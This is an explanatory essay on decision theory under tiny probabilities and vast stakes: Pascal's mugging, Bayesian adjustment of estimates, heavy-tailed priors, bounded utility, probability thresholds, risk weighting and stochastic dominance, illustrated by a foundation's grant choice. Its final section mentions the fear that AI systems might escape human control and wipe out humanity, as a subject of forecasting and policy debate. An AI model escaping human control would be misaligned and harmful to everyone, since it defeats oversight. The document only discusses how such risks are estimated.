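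A third commenter showed how a modest credence in an extreme claim can distort an average. Gravity weakens with the square of distance, so the correct exponent is −2. Someone who didn't know this might give 3.3% to each of two wrong answers, −20 and −200, and the remaining 93.3% to the right one. Their average exponent would be about −9.2, which countless measurements rule out. The wrong answers dominate the average, despite their low credence, because they are so extreme. Physicists can correct this error by measuring gravity, but nobody can make a similar measurement of the far future, so estimates of it depend heavily on the prior.

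### Pulling rough estimates towards a prior

Karnofsky (2011), in *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, suggests a way to combine a prior with an estimate. He starts with two restaurants. A new one has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's rating more. The website BeerAdvocate handles this problem by treating every beer as if it already had ten reviews at the site's average, 3.66. By that formula, the new restaurant would score

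(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 ≈ 3.97

and the older one about 4.70.

Karnofsky thinks many donors ignore this lesson. They calculate a charity's value from a series of rough guesses and trust the result as much as they would a measurement. Someone who always did this might let a child drown to avoid ruining a $1,000 suit, because they had guessed that the same money could save two lives through medical research.

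*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (Kaas, 2013), a reply to Karnofsky, gives a simple case that shows what a careful donor would do instead. A charity wants to invent "metawidgets". Before any study, the donor assigns a 49.99% chance that the work is worth nothing, a 50% chance that it is worth 1 unit and a 0.01% chance that it is worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. A study then reports a value of 100. The study has a 50% chance of finding the true value, and otherwise its result is one of the three values at random.

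The study is four times as likely to report 100 if the true value is 100 as if it is 0 or 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the charity is worth 100 rises from 0.01% to about 0.04%. The donor's expected value rises by only about 6%, to 0.54, even though the study is right more often than not. However, this small increase depends on the prior falling as the claimed value rises. If the donor gave the same 0.01% to a value of a million, that possibility alone would add 100 units to the expected value before the study and about 400 after it.

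Karnofsky's own model uses normal distributions, the familiar bell curves. Suppose that a donor's experience suggests that the value of an action is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (Zero stands for an average action, which may still do some good.) Someone then estimates that an action is worth X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule gives an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance:

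adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (1 + s²)

If the estimate is 10 and the error is 1, the adjusted value is 5. For a very rough estimate, Karnofsky assumes that the error is as large as the estimate itself, so that s = X and the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The result is then

adjusted value = X / (X² + 1)

| Estimate X | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 |
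| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 100 | about 0.01 |

The adjusted value peaks at X = 1 and then falls, so for large X, a claim ten times as large counts for about a tenth as much. Karnofsky applies this to Pascal's mugging. A donor who discounts the mugger's claim by 99.99% still values it at 0.0001X, which grows with every larger promise. But under the formula, larger promises make the offer less attractive. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue, and in it a friend gives Pascal related advice, which is to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. The two then discuss how far this would protect him.

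A large claim deserves more weight when more evidence supports it. In *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, a second post from 2011, Karnofsky considers several independent estimates that each give X with an error of X. With K of them, the formula becomes KX/(K + X²), which peaks at √K/2 when X is √K. Four estimates raise the peak from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concludes that donors with poor information should focus on checking a charity's case from different angles. But Kaas points out that the checks have to cover every uncertain step. The foundation could have a hundred estimates of the size of the future population and still not know whether its project reduces the risk of extinction.

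Whether the adjusted value falls depends on how quickly the error grows with the estimate. In the comments on the second post, Toby Ord doubted that the error should grow as fast as the estimate, and suggested setting it to half the estimate or the square root of the estimate. With half the estimate, the curve has the same shape and the adjusted value peaks at 1. With the square root, the formula becomes X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. Karnofsky defended an error in proportion to the estimate because it keeps the chance of a complete mistake constant. If he calculated that bednets save a life for $0.0001, he would suspect a mistake in his work.

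This is reasonable for a back-of-the-envelope calculation. But the foundation must avoid discounting the same claim twice. Kaas notes that people often lower an estimate before sharing it because it seems too good to be true. If the staff's estimate of one in 100 million already includes their doubts, they shouldn't apply the formula to it as though it were a raw measurement.

### When the prior has a heavy tail

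The main objection to Karnofsky's model, which Carl Shulman raised in the comments on Karnofsky's second post, is that no sensible prior is normal. Vaccines in poor countries save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich countries, but a normal prior implies that no donor should ever believe this. If an average charity is worth 0, one at the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above average, and one a hundred times as good is about 128 above. The chance of this is less than one in 10^3,500, so fraud would be a more likely explanation whatever the evidence.

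Shulman also turned the prior into a "charity doomsday argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of a long and prosperous future, some past projects were immensely valuable. For a few million dollars a year, for example, astronomers found and tracked 90% of the asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. But under the normal prior, almost certainly no project is immensely valuable. A donor who used this prior would therefore conclude, without studying any threat to humanity, that humanity almost certainly has no great future.

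Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior isn't realistic for lives saved, but thought that a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the value is normal, would support the same conclusions. Whether it does depends on the errors in the estimates. Suppose estimates are usually wrong by some constant factor, and the errors are spread as widely as the prior when both are measured in logarithms. The adjusted value then grows as the square root of the claimed value, so a claim a million times larger counts a thousand times as much. Larger claims count for less only if a worthless project can easily be given an estimate of any size, as when the estimate is a mugger's promise.

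Even if we grant Karnofsky's assumption about errors, the tail of the prior can reverse the result. Suppose that the prior is symmetric around zero and that the chance of a value beyond v falls as v^(−a). An estimate of X with an error of X is weak evidence. It favours a true value of X over a true value of 0 by a factor of only about 1.65, however large X is. So the chance that the true value is somewhere around X remains proportional to X^(−a), as it was before the estimate. Multiplying this chance by the value gives

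X × X^(−a) = X^(1−a)

A loss of the same size is also possible, but it fits the estimate less well and so doesn't cancel the gain. The formula gives the rough behaviour of the adjusted value for large X when a is below 2. (When a is above 2, ordinary values contribute more, and the adjusted value falls as 1/X, as it does with a normal prior.)

| Tail exponent a | Weight of a claim 100 times as large |
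|---|---|
| 1.5 | One tenth as much |
| 1 | About the same |
| 0.5 | Ten times as much |

After the adjustment, larger claims still gain weight if a is below 1, and they lose weight only if a is above 1. The same boundary separates finite from infinite expected values. A donor whose prior has a tail too heavy for a finite average therefore can't use Karnofsky's method to justify refusing the mugger.

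Karnofsky recognised this in a reply to critics, writing that the crucial question is whether the prior chance of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. He expected his conclusions to hold for any reasonable prior that passes this test, and thought priors that fail it have unacceptable consequences. Kaas objects that a probability has to come from a model of the world, so a donor can't choose one because it leads to sensible decisions. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014), a later attempt to formalise similar ideas, ran into the same difficulty and uses medians because distributions with extremely heavy tails gave unrealistically high means.

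### Looking for the right tail

Data on charities might help to settle the question. Dickens (2025), in *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law*, fitted a power law to estimates of the health gained per dollar for 93 global health programmes. The best fit was a = 1.11, just above the boundary. The data did not differ significantly from the power law in a statistical test, but a log-normal distribution also fitted well. The two distributions differ mainly in the far tail, where a sample of 93 has few or no examples.

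Errors in the estimates make the tail look heavier than it is. Dickens simulated this and found that the true exponent would be about 1.15 if the estimates were typically off by 50%, and about 1.8 if they were off by 100%. In simulated samples of 93 programmes, the fitted exponent also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.27.

These differences are large enough to change the foundation's decision. If its prior had an exponent of 1.11 in both directions, a claim a million times larger would count for about a fifth as much. At 1.8 it would count for about 1/60,000 as much, and at 0.84, one standard deviation below the fitted figure, about nine times as much. The data also describe health programmes, so using them for a project that might affect 10^24 people means extending the curve far beyond the sample.

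The economist Robin Hanson argues that the chance of having a vast impact must be small because few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a vast number of others. In a world where one person controls what happens to N people, only about one person in N has that power. Before someone learns anything about their own position, they should give themselves about a 1/N chance of being that person. Multiplying N lives by 1/N gives one life, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

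This is a better justification than convenience because it explains why the probability falls as the stakes rise. Kaas raises two difficulties. First, anyone with even a small credence that Hanson's reasoning is mistaken has to include that possibility in the calculation, which brings back the enormous stakes. Second, the reasoning makes our apparent situation very surprising. Either people alive now are in an extraordinarily rare position, with a vast future depending on the next few centuries, or that future is an illusion, perhaps because settling other stars is impossible for reasons nobody yet understands.

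Kaas also argues that very low priors don't match how people would respond to evidence. Imagine a magic coin that always lands heads if a vast future exists and people can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Forty heads in a row would multiply the odds by about a trillion. Anyone who would change their mind after forty heads can't have started with odds much below one in a trillion. This rules out a prior as low as one in 3↑↑↑↑3 for those people. The argument is less of a problem for Thorstad, since forty heads would also persuade someone who started at 10^-10.

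Ordinary evidence can be just as strong. The prior odds against a particular person in a foreign city being a friend may be billions to one, but seeing the person's face overcomes them in a moment. The extinction project has no comparably strong evidence to support it.

Kaas works out how much evidence a moderately heavy tail would require. Take a prior with a = 1.5 and a minimum of ten lives saved per $1 million. One charity in 1,000 then saves at least 1,000 lives for that sum, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Health aid claims the lower figure and work on existential risk the higher one. The higher figure is a hundred times larger and a thousand times less likely, so it needs evidence about ten times as strong as the evidence for health aid to reach the same expected value. Kaas thinks careful reasoning could provide this. But health aid has trials that measure deaths, and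 reasoning about extinction has no similar test, so a factor of ten may be harder to find than it sounds. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from AI, funded Kaas's essay.)

Karnofsky agreed with the essay's title. He aimed his argument at charities that offer only a small chance of a huge payoff, and he was willing to support work on existential risk if the case for it was strong. In the comments on Kaas's essay, the philosopher Nick Beckstead noted that GiveWell had already made global catastrophic risks a research priority.

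Beckstead also suggested a version of Karnofsky's prior that avoids the doomsday argument, in which donors compare actions by all their effects, including distant ones, instead of by lives saved directly. Saving a child from malaria may slightly speed up economic growth or make the world more stable, so its value also rises if the future is vast. The gap between the two applicants would then be smaller than it looks. Kaas tried to calculate one such effect, the earlier settlement of space. On his very rough assumptions, $1 million of health aid does as much good this way as lowering the risk of extinction by about one in 10^15. The foundation's staff estimated that their project would lower that risk by one in 10^8, ten million times more, so this particular effect wouldn't close the gap.

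### The optimizer's curse

Donors have a further reason for caution when they choose the option with the highest estimated value. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. The highest estimate is often one whose error happened to be large and positive.

Suppose that three projects are all worth 0, and that the estimate of each one's value has a random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 on average. With thirty projects, it will be about 2. Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some other figures in a correction to their original paper after finding an error in a simulation. The corrected results still show that the disappointment, meaning the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate,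 shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. This is because a clearly better option will usually have the highest estimate even without a favourable error.

The curse can also lead people to choose the wrong option. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The label on the first box is exact and says 50. Each of the other nine contains 45 coins, but its label is off by the difference between the rolls of two 20-sided dice. The nine labels read

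53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45, 54

Someone who trusts the labels will take the box marked 60 and get 45 coins, five fewer than the first box contains.

Smith and Winkler's remedy, like Karnofsky's, is to combine each estimate with a prior by Bayes' rule. Here the prior can come from the labels. The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 72. The dice alone would produce a variance of about 67, so nearly all the differences between the labels are probably noise. If we keep only 7% of each noisy label's distance from the average, which is the share of the variance that the dice don't explain, the estimate for the box marked 60 falls to about 49.4, and the first box becomes the best choice. Statisticians call this method hierarchical modelling. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that its author co-wrote a similar analysis, which appeared a year after Smith and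 Winkler's.

If all the estimates were equally noisy and shared the same prior, the correction would lower every high estimate without changing their ranking. It changes the decision when one option is much better measured than another, as in the foundation's case. The foundation has only two applicants, but the people who proposed the extinction project may have looked at dozens of speculative causes before choosing this one.

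Suppose the staff compared thirty causes, all equally effective, and their errors had a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The best cause would typically look about a hundred times as good as it really was. In the original example with a trillion future people, the extinction project was forty times better than the malaria programme, so selection alone could account for the whole lead. If the errors had a standard deviation of only a factor of two, the best of thirty would look about four times too good, and the extinction project would keep most of its lead. The staff can't tell which error size is closer to the truth, because nobody has a record of past extinction projects showing how large such errors usually are.

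## The view that expected value needs a limit

Karnofsky's correction stops a mugger only if credence falls fast enough as the stakes rise, and the foundation's staff can't be sure that theirs does. Other writers accept the probabilities but change how people use them, so that raising the stakes beyond some point no longer makes an option much better.

### A ceiling on utility

If no outcome can have a utility above C, and achieving nothing has a utility of 0, then a chance p of any outcome adds at most p × C. Suppose the foundation's director counts about one unit per life when few lives are at stake, but never lets the total exceed 10 billion units. A one in 100 million chance of saving people is then worth at most 100 units, however many future people the staff imagine, which is less than the malaria programme's 250.

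If the director also sets a floor for bad outcomes, every gamble has a finite expected utility. This applies to the St Petersburg game, de Blanc's sums over computable worlds and Wilkinson's model of the far future. Kosonen notes in *Tiny probabilities of great value* that the standard axioms for expected utility usually require such limits. The economist Robert Aumann, whom Tarsney quotes, argued more directly that someone with unbounded utility would give up a long, happy and useful life for a gamble with a one in 10^100 chance of something better and death otherwise. Aumann found this about as hard to accept as infinite utility.

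The result depends on where the ceiling is. With a ceiling of 25 billion units, the extinction project could at best tie with the malaria programme, and with a ceiling of a trillion, it could be worth up to 10,000 units. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't determine where the ceiling should be. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that they allow people to maximise the expectation of any increasing function of lives saved. They even allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

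A ceiling also makes people nearly indifferent to further gains once things are going well. One function with a ceiling of 10 billion is u(N) = C × N/(N + C), where N is the number of good lives and C is 10 billion.

| Good lives already in the world | Utility | Value of one more life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | about 1 million | about 1 |
| 10 billion | 5 billion | 0.25 |
| 100 billion | 9.1 billion | 0.008 |
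| 10 trillion | 9.99 billion | one millionth |

Turning the same curve upside down to value terrible outcomes leads to strange choices. If 100 billion people are certain to live in misery, the utility is about −9.1 billion. A gamble with a 90% chance of a quadrillion miserable lives and a 10% chance of none has an expected utility of about −9.0 billion. So the director would take the gamble, even though it will probably make the number of victims 10,000 times larger.

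Even with a ceiling, the extinction project may be worth more than the malaria programme. The first calculation treated the lives saved as the only lives in the world. Suppose instead that humanity has a 20% chance of dying out, in which case the number of lives stays near zero, and otherwise goes on to have a quadrillion good lives. If humanity survives, total value will be so close to the ceiling that saving 250 more people adds almost nothing. The malaria programme's 250 units therefore count only in the 20% of cases where humanity dies out, which makes them worth 50. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in 100 million still adds about 100 units. If the risk of extinction were 1%, the malaria programme would be worth only 2.5 units. This is why, as Tarsney found, people with bounded utility can still favour tiny reductions in a risk.

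Tarsney considers a stricter version, in which every outcome at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives has the same utility. Further improvements would make no difference to decisions under risk, which Tarsney finds implausible. A better defence of the ceiling is that utility describes a person's attitude to gambles, not the worth of a life. The director can agree that the trillionth life matters as much as the first, and will always save it if doing so requires no sacrifice. This answers the objection that a ceiling makes later lives worthless, but not the objection about the gamble with a quadrillion victims.

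### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested a different solution to the St Petersburg problem in a letter of 1714, disregarding very small probabilities. Buffon later put the threshold at about one in 10,000. Condorcet proposed a lower one, and in the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel treated chances of one in a million as negligible in ordinary life.

A probability threshold gives the St Petersburg game a finite expected value, because each possible ending adds $1 and the threshold excludes all the late ones. The game is worth $13 under Buffon's threshold, which keeps the first 13 endings, and $19 under Borel's.

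Monton (2019) gives the modern defence in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging will very probably end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Monton concludes that they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The proposed threshold is five in 10^16, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 51 times in a row, and it makes the St Petersburg game worth $50. Under this threshold, Bostrom's Pascal, who gives the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion, would keep his wallet. But the pub mugger's one chance in a quadrillion is just above the threshold, and the foundation's one in 100 million is far above it.

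Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists four main objections to ignoring probabilities below a threshold, two about wrong decisions and two about arbitrariness, but defends the practice because of limits on what people can know. If the staff can't tell a chance of one in 10^16 from one in 10^20, multiplying either by a vast payoff gives a meaningless number. This is a good reason to ignore small probabilities that are guesses, but not those that have been calculated exactly, such as the chance of a particular order in a shuffled deck. The argument therefore supports judging probabilities by the evidence behind them more than by their size.

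### Dividing one chance into many

Suppose the foundation adopts a threshold of one in 10 million and receives 100 applications for independent projects, each with a one in 100 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. The staff assess them one at a time, treat each chance as zero and reject them all. But the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 10^-8)^100 ≈ 10^-6

or about one in a million, ten times the threshold. If someone had submitted the same projects as one programme, the staff would have counted its full expected value. They could approve the programme on Monday and reject every part of it on Tuesday.

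The same problem arises with risks. Somebody who ignores a one in 100 million risk of catastrophe 100 million times has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The threshold could be applied to a whole policy instead of a single choice, but the foundation's policy is itself part of what all foundations do, and their grants are part of everything people do to prevent catastrophes. The larger the group of choices, the less the threshold excludes, and if the group included every long shot that anyone will ever take, the threshold would exclude almost nothing.

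People can also divide a single gamble into less probable outcomes by describing it in more detail. A project might have a one-in-a-million chance of saving about a billion people. If the staff list each exact number of people it might save, each number could have a probability below one in a trillion, and the rule would exclude them all. Similarly, a fixed threshold would exclude every possible order of a shuffled deck. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that rules that ignore improbable states of the world cannot avoid depending on how someone divides the possibilities.

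### Better ways to state the rule, and how to exploit them

Kosonen gives the simplest version, which is to assume that very improbable outcomes won't happen and then maximise expected utility. Tarsney compares several improvements. One ignores the least probable outcomes only up to a fixed total probability, so there are always some outcomes left to consider. But splitting an outcome into finer descriptions can still make each part improbable enough to ignore. Such rules can also permit plainly inferior choices. If one of two otherwise identical grants comes with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a million more people, someone who ignores that chance will see no difference between them.

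*Tail discounting* handles both problems better. The staff rank a grant's possible results from worst to best and ignore a small share at each end, say 0.01%. They can remove these extremes or replace them with the nearest result that remains. Listing the results in more detail doesn't change their order, so it doesn't change what the staff ignore. They can also use the extremes to break ties, which would settle the choice between the two nearly identical grants.

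But tail discounting doesn't solve the problem of the 100 applications. If the staff disregard a probability of one in 10 million at each end of the range of outcomes, they remove the whole chance of success from each project taken alone, but only about a tenth of it from the combined programme. Tail discounting also gives full weight to small changes in larger probabilities, such as a fall in the risk of extinction from 20% to 19.999999%. Survival and extinction both have large probabilities in this case, so cutting off the tails barely changes the project's expected value.

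Tarsney describes *quantile discounting* as a way to resist small changes like this one. The staff compare two grants percentile by percentile. If one grant does better over only a tiny range of percentiles, however large its gain there, they choose the other as long as it does better over a large enough range. A guaranteed improvement would then always beat a small enough reduction in the risk of extinction. The drawback is the cycle of preferences described earlier. With a threshold of 10^-15, such a cycle has at least 10^15 steps, so it would be hard to exploit in practice.

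Kosonen has studied a quicker way to exploit people who ignore small probabilities. Suppose a donor treats any probability below one in 10 million as zero. She has a 1% chance of being offered a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million people. If she is offered the choice, she will take the gamble, because its chance of success is above her threshold. But before she knows whether she will be offered it, the gamble's total chance of success is one in 100 million, which she treats as zero. She therefore prefers a plan to save the one life, which is worth a 1% chance of a life, or $40 at $4,000 a life. She will pay somebody $10 now to remove the gamble from the later choice, although she could get the same result for nothing by turning the gamble down when the time came.

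Fanatics can lose money in a similar way. Kosonen adds payments to Russell's pair of St Petersburg games, one of which has slightly better prizes. Once a fanatic with a ticket for the better game learns what she has won, she will pay $100 to exchange that ticket for one to the other game, which nobody has played yet. She can foresee this, so she pays $50 beforehand to make the exchange impossible. She could have kept the better ticket for free by refusing every offer. This weakens the case for fanaticism more than it strengthens the case for thresholds, because exploiting the fanatic requires a game with infinitely many possible prizes, whereas ordinary gambles are enough to exploit the donor.

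Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* also replies by pointing to the costs of fanaticism. Fanatics might hope to avoid an endless search for infinite value because their chances of causing it and preventing it cancel out, but Barrett thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if these chances always cancelled exactly.

Kosonen describes one further version, in which people set aside whatever they *know* won't happen, regardless of its probability, and then maximise expected utility. On a common view, nobody knows before the draw that a particular ticket in a fair lottery will lose, however many tickets there are. Most people would say they do know that the mugger has no magic powers, so this version fits the intuition that the mugger's offer is worse than a lottery ticket with the same odds. But it is much less clear whether the foundation's staff know that the extinction project won't make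 a difference, and philosophers disagree about how much certainty knowledge requires.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* keeps every probability but changes how much each one counts. List the possible utilities from worst to best as u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and let p₂ be the chance of doing at least as well as u₂, p₃ the chance of doing at least as well as u₃, and so on. The value of the gamble is

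u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The person starts with the utility of the worst possible result, since they will get at least that much, and adds the utility of each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that improvement. The function rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the sum is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only 25% of its utility, so the person is averse to risk.

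This theory can explain the choices in Allais's example. If r(p) = p^1.3 and utility equals dollars, the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth about $2,393, less than the certain $2,400. In the other pair, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth about $592 and the 34% chance of $2,400 about $590. A person with this weighting function therefore chooses the certain $2,400 in the first pair and the 33% chance of $2,500 in the second, a combination inconsistent with ordinary expected utility.

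Risk aversion can greatly reduce the value of a long shot. With r(p) = p², a one in 100 million chance of saving V people, and no one otherwise, is worth V/10^16 lives. V would have to be 2.5 × 10^18 to equal the malaria programme's 250 lives, instead of the 25 billion that expected value requires. But as long as r(p) is above zero, a large enough payoff can make up for the weighting, so a risk-averse person can still be a fanatic. If r is zero for small enough probabilities, the theory becomes another form of probability threshold. Otherwise, it also needs a ceiling on utility to avoid fanaticism.

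The effect can also go the other way. Suppose extinction is the worst outcome and the project raises humanity's chance of survival by one in 100 million. The weight given to that increase depends on the chance of survival without the project.

| Chance of survival beforehand | Weight under expected value | Weight when r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 × 10^-8 | 1 × 10^-16 |
| 40% | 1 × 10^-8 | 0.8 × 10^-8 |
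| 80% | 1 × 10^-8 | 1.6 × 10^-8 |
| 99% | 1 × 10^-8 | about 2 × 10^-8 |

If humanity will probably survive, extinction is an unlikely disaster, and a risk-averse person will pay more than expected value suggests to make it less likely, as people do when they buy insurance. The malaria programme saves 250 people whether or not humanity survives, so it still counts for 250. With an 80% chance of survival and a trillion future people, the extinction project is worth about 16,000 lives instead of 10,000. Someone who chooses the malaria programme because it is "safe" is being cautious about whether the grant achieves anything, but someone just as cautious about how the world turns out may choose the extinction project.

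A risk-averse person also gives extra weight to the possibility that survival leads to something worse than extinction. Suppose that if humanity survives, its future will be either very good or equally bad. Someone who maximises expected value will want humanity to survive if the good future is more likely than the bad one. A risk-averse person with r(p) = p² will want this only if the chance of the good future exceeds about 71%. Risk aversion therefore supports preventing extinction only for people who are already fairly optimistic.

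Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, objects that each decision belongs to a longer series. Unless they are extremely risk-averse, people who consider the whole series would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time, because good and bad luck tend to even out. This argument is convincing for malaria grants but less so for the extinction project, since even a thousand independent grants like it would have only about a one in 100,000 chance of making any difference.

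### Requiring only stochastic dominance

The arguments for fanaticism relied heavily on stochastic dominance. Tarsney uses the same principle to limit what expected value can demand. In an example of stochastic dominance, one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates even though the $1 ticket does better on heads, because both are equally likely to pay at least $1 and only the $2 ticket can pay $2.

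Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option, and Tarsney proposes that rationality forbids nothing else. This seems far too permissive, since it appears to allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney replies that people are also uncertain about everything their choice doesn't affect. For example, a young woman choosing a pension fund cares about her total wealth at 65, most of which may depend on other things. Similarly, someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there already is.

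Suppose that this *background uncertainty* follows a Laplace distribution. It has a peak in the middle, and moving a distance ρ further out on either side divides the probability density by about 2.7. Now compare a sure gain of s lives with a chance p of saving V lives, and pick any target for the world's total value. The sure gain makes the difference if the rest of the world falls short of the target by s or less. The gamble makes the difference if it succeeds and the shortfall is V or less. For a target below the peak, if the rest of the world falls short at all, the shortfall is x or less with probability 1 − e^(−x/ρ). The gamble therefore does at least as well as the sure gain if

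p × (1 − e^(−V/ρ)) ≥ 1 − e^(−s/ρ)

The gamble does even better at higher targets, so this condition is enough for the gamble to dominate. If V is small compared with ρ, the condition is roughly p × V ≥ s, the rule of expected value. If V is much larger than ρ, the condition is roughly p ≥ s/ρ, and the size of the payoff no longer matters. The table shows both effects for a sure gain of one life when ρ is a billion lives.

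| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Expected value favours it above | Dominance requires it above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 630 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 billion |
| 10^52 | 1 in 10^52 | 1 in 1 billion |

Tarsney proves more general versions of both effects. With enough background uncertainty, the option with the higher expected value dominates, but this takes much more uncertainty when its advantage depends on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. The result requires the tails of the background distribution to fall no faster than exponentially. With a bell curve, outcomes that miss a very low target nearly always miss it narrowly, so a small sure gain would be more useful than a long shot.

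Under this rule, unlike under expected value, the most extreme model doesn't determine the result. If the staff gave a 1% credence to background uncertainty a million times wider, centred on the same value, the threshold for very large payoffs would fall by only about 1%. The rule also gives some guidance when both options have undefined expected values. For example, if saving a child leaves the rest of the world unchanged, it improves every possible outcome, so doing nothing is a dominated option.

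The director's earlier calculations left out uncertainty about the rest of the world, including how many people and animals have ever lived, whether their lives were good on balance, and whether there is life on other planets. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) concludes that in real circumstances, anyone who respects stochastic dominance must very often rank options by expected value, but still has some freedom in extreme cases. For the foundation, the sure gain is 250 lives and p is one in 100 million, so with a trillion future people the extinction project dominates if ρ is at least 25 billion lives. Everyone who prefers more value to less would then have to choose it, including a director whose utility never exceeds 10 billion units.

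It may seem absurd that a decision about malaria could depend on how many animals lived in the distant past. Someone who cares only about the difference her own grant makes can ignore those animals, but she must then accept choices that are worse by stochastic dominance for the world as a whole. People who are cautious about the total value in the world can't ignore them, because that total includes the past.

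The limit is also weaker than a threshold on probability alone, because the smaller the sacrifice, the smaller the probability a person may ignore. At $4,000 a life, $5 given to malaria work saves 1/800 of a life. If ρ is 25 billion lives, a person has to give up that $5 for any gamble with more than a five in 100 trillion chance of saving a vast number of people. Kosonen likewise notes that stochastic dominance can require fanatical choices. Someone who thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that a mugger will keep his promise may refuse him the $5 only if ρ is below about 12.5 trillion lives, and even then the rule also permits paying him.

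## The view that documented harms come first in public decisions

A private donor who finds both of the foundation's grants defensible can follow her own judgement. An official who makes the same choice spends money that taxpayers were required to pay, and may also restrict what other people can do. Some writers conclude that officials should deal with documented harms first, even if a donor could reasonably choose otherwise.

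Suppose a government ministry, instead of the foundation, had to choose which of the two applicants gets the $1 million. Anyone can check the case for the malaria programme, because researchers have compared deaths with and without the medicine. If deaths don't fall during the peak months, the ministry can change the programme or stop it, and voters can blame the minister who approved it. The extinction project can't be tested this way. A trial would need about 25 quadrillion planets with the project and as many without it to detect a fall in risk from 20% to 19.999999%. If the world survived, nobody could tell whether the money had helped, so nobody could hold the minister responsible if the project had failed.

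Taxpayers also have different priorities. Nearly all of them think saving a child is good, but someone who sees no value in creating new lives can object to including a trillion future people in the staff's calculation. If the ministry may rely only on reasons that both kinds of taxpayer accept, it can count only the eight billion people alive now. The extinction project then saves 80 lives in expectation, compared with 250 for the malaria programme.

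This result holds without a ceiling on utility. It also holds if the risk of extinction is 20% or 50%, because the comparison depends only on how much the project lowers that risk. But if $1 million lowered the risk by more than about three in 100 million, the extinction project would save more of the people alive today. The ministry would then have to defend that figure to the public.

### Probabilities that officials cannot defend

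Writers defend this view most often in the debate about artificial intelligence. Some researchers fear that future AI systems will escape human control and wipe out humanity, while others want governments to deal first with harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that officials who act on a forecast must be able to explain it. For example, if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, everyone would ask for their evidence. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for instance, would burden many people and companies now because of a speculative later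 risk. They don't object to companies and other private decision-makers using the same forecasts.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 10% risk of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority. They object that nobody can show a sceptic that the figure is anywhere near 10%. An official who privately believes it still has no right to impose rules on that basis, just as a judge who feels sure of someone's guilt can't convict without evidence. Larger stakes don't justify the rules either, because they don't add to the evidence the official can show.

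A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but human extinction by AI has no close precedent. A reliable model can also support a forecast. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Forecasts of the risk from AI therefore rely on personal judgement, and experts' estimates differ by more than a factor of 100.

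A track record can show whether a forecaster tends to overestimate small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor are too pessimistic in concluding that nobody can detect this habit. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to tell them apart under a standard scoring rule. But if both answer the same questions, the luck they share cancels out, and about 1,100 questions with true probabilities below 1% would be enough. A good record on those questions might still not carry over to extinction, so it might not replace an explanation for a forecast of that risk.

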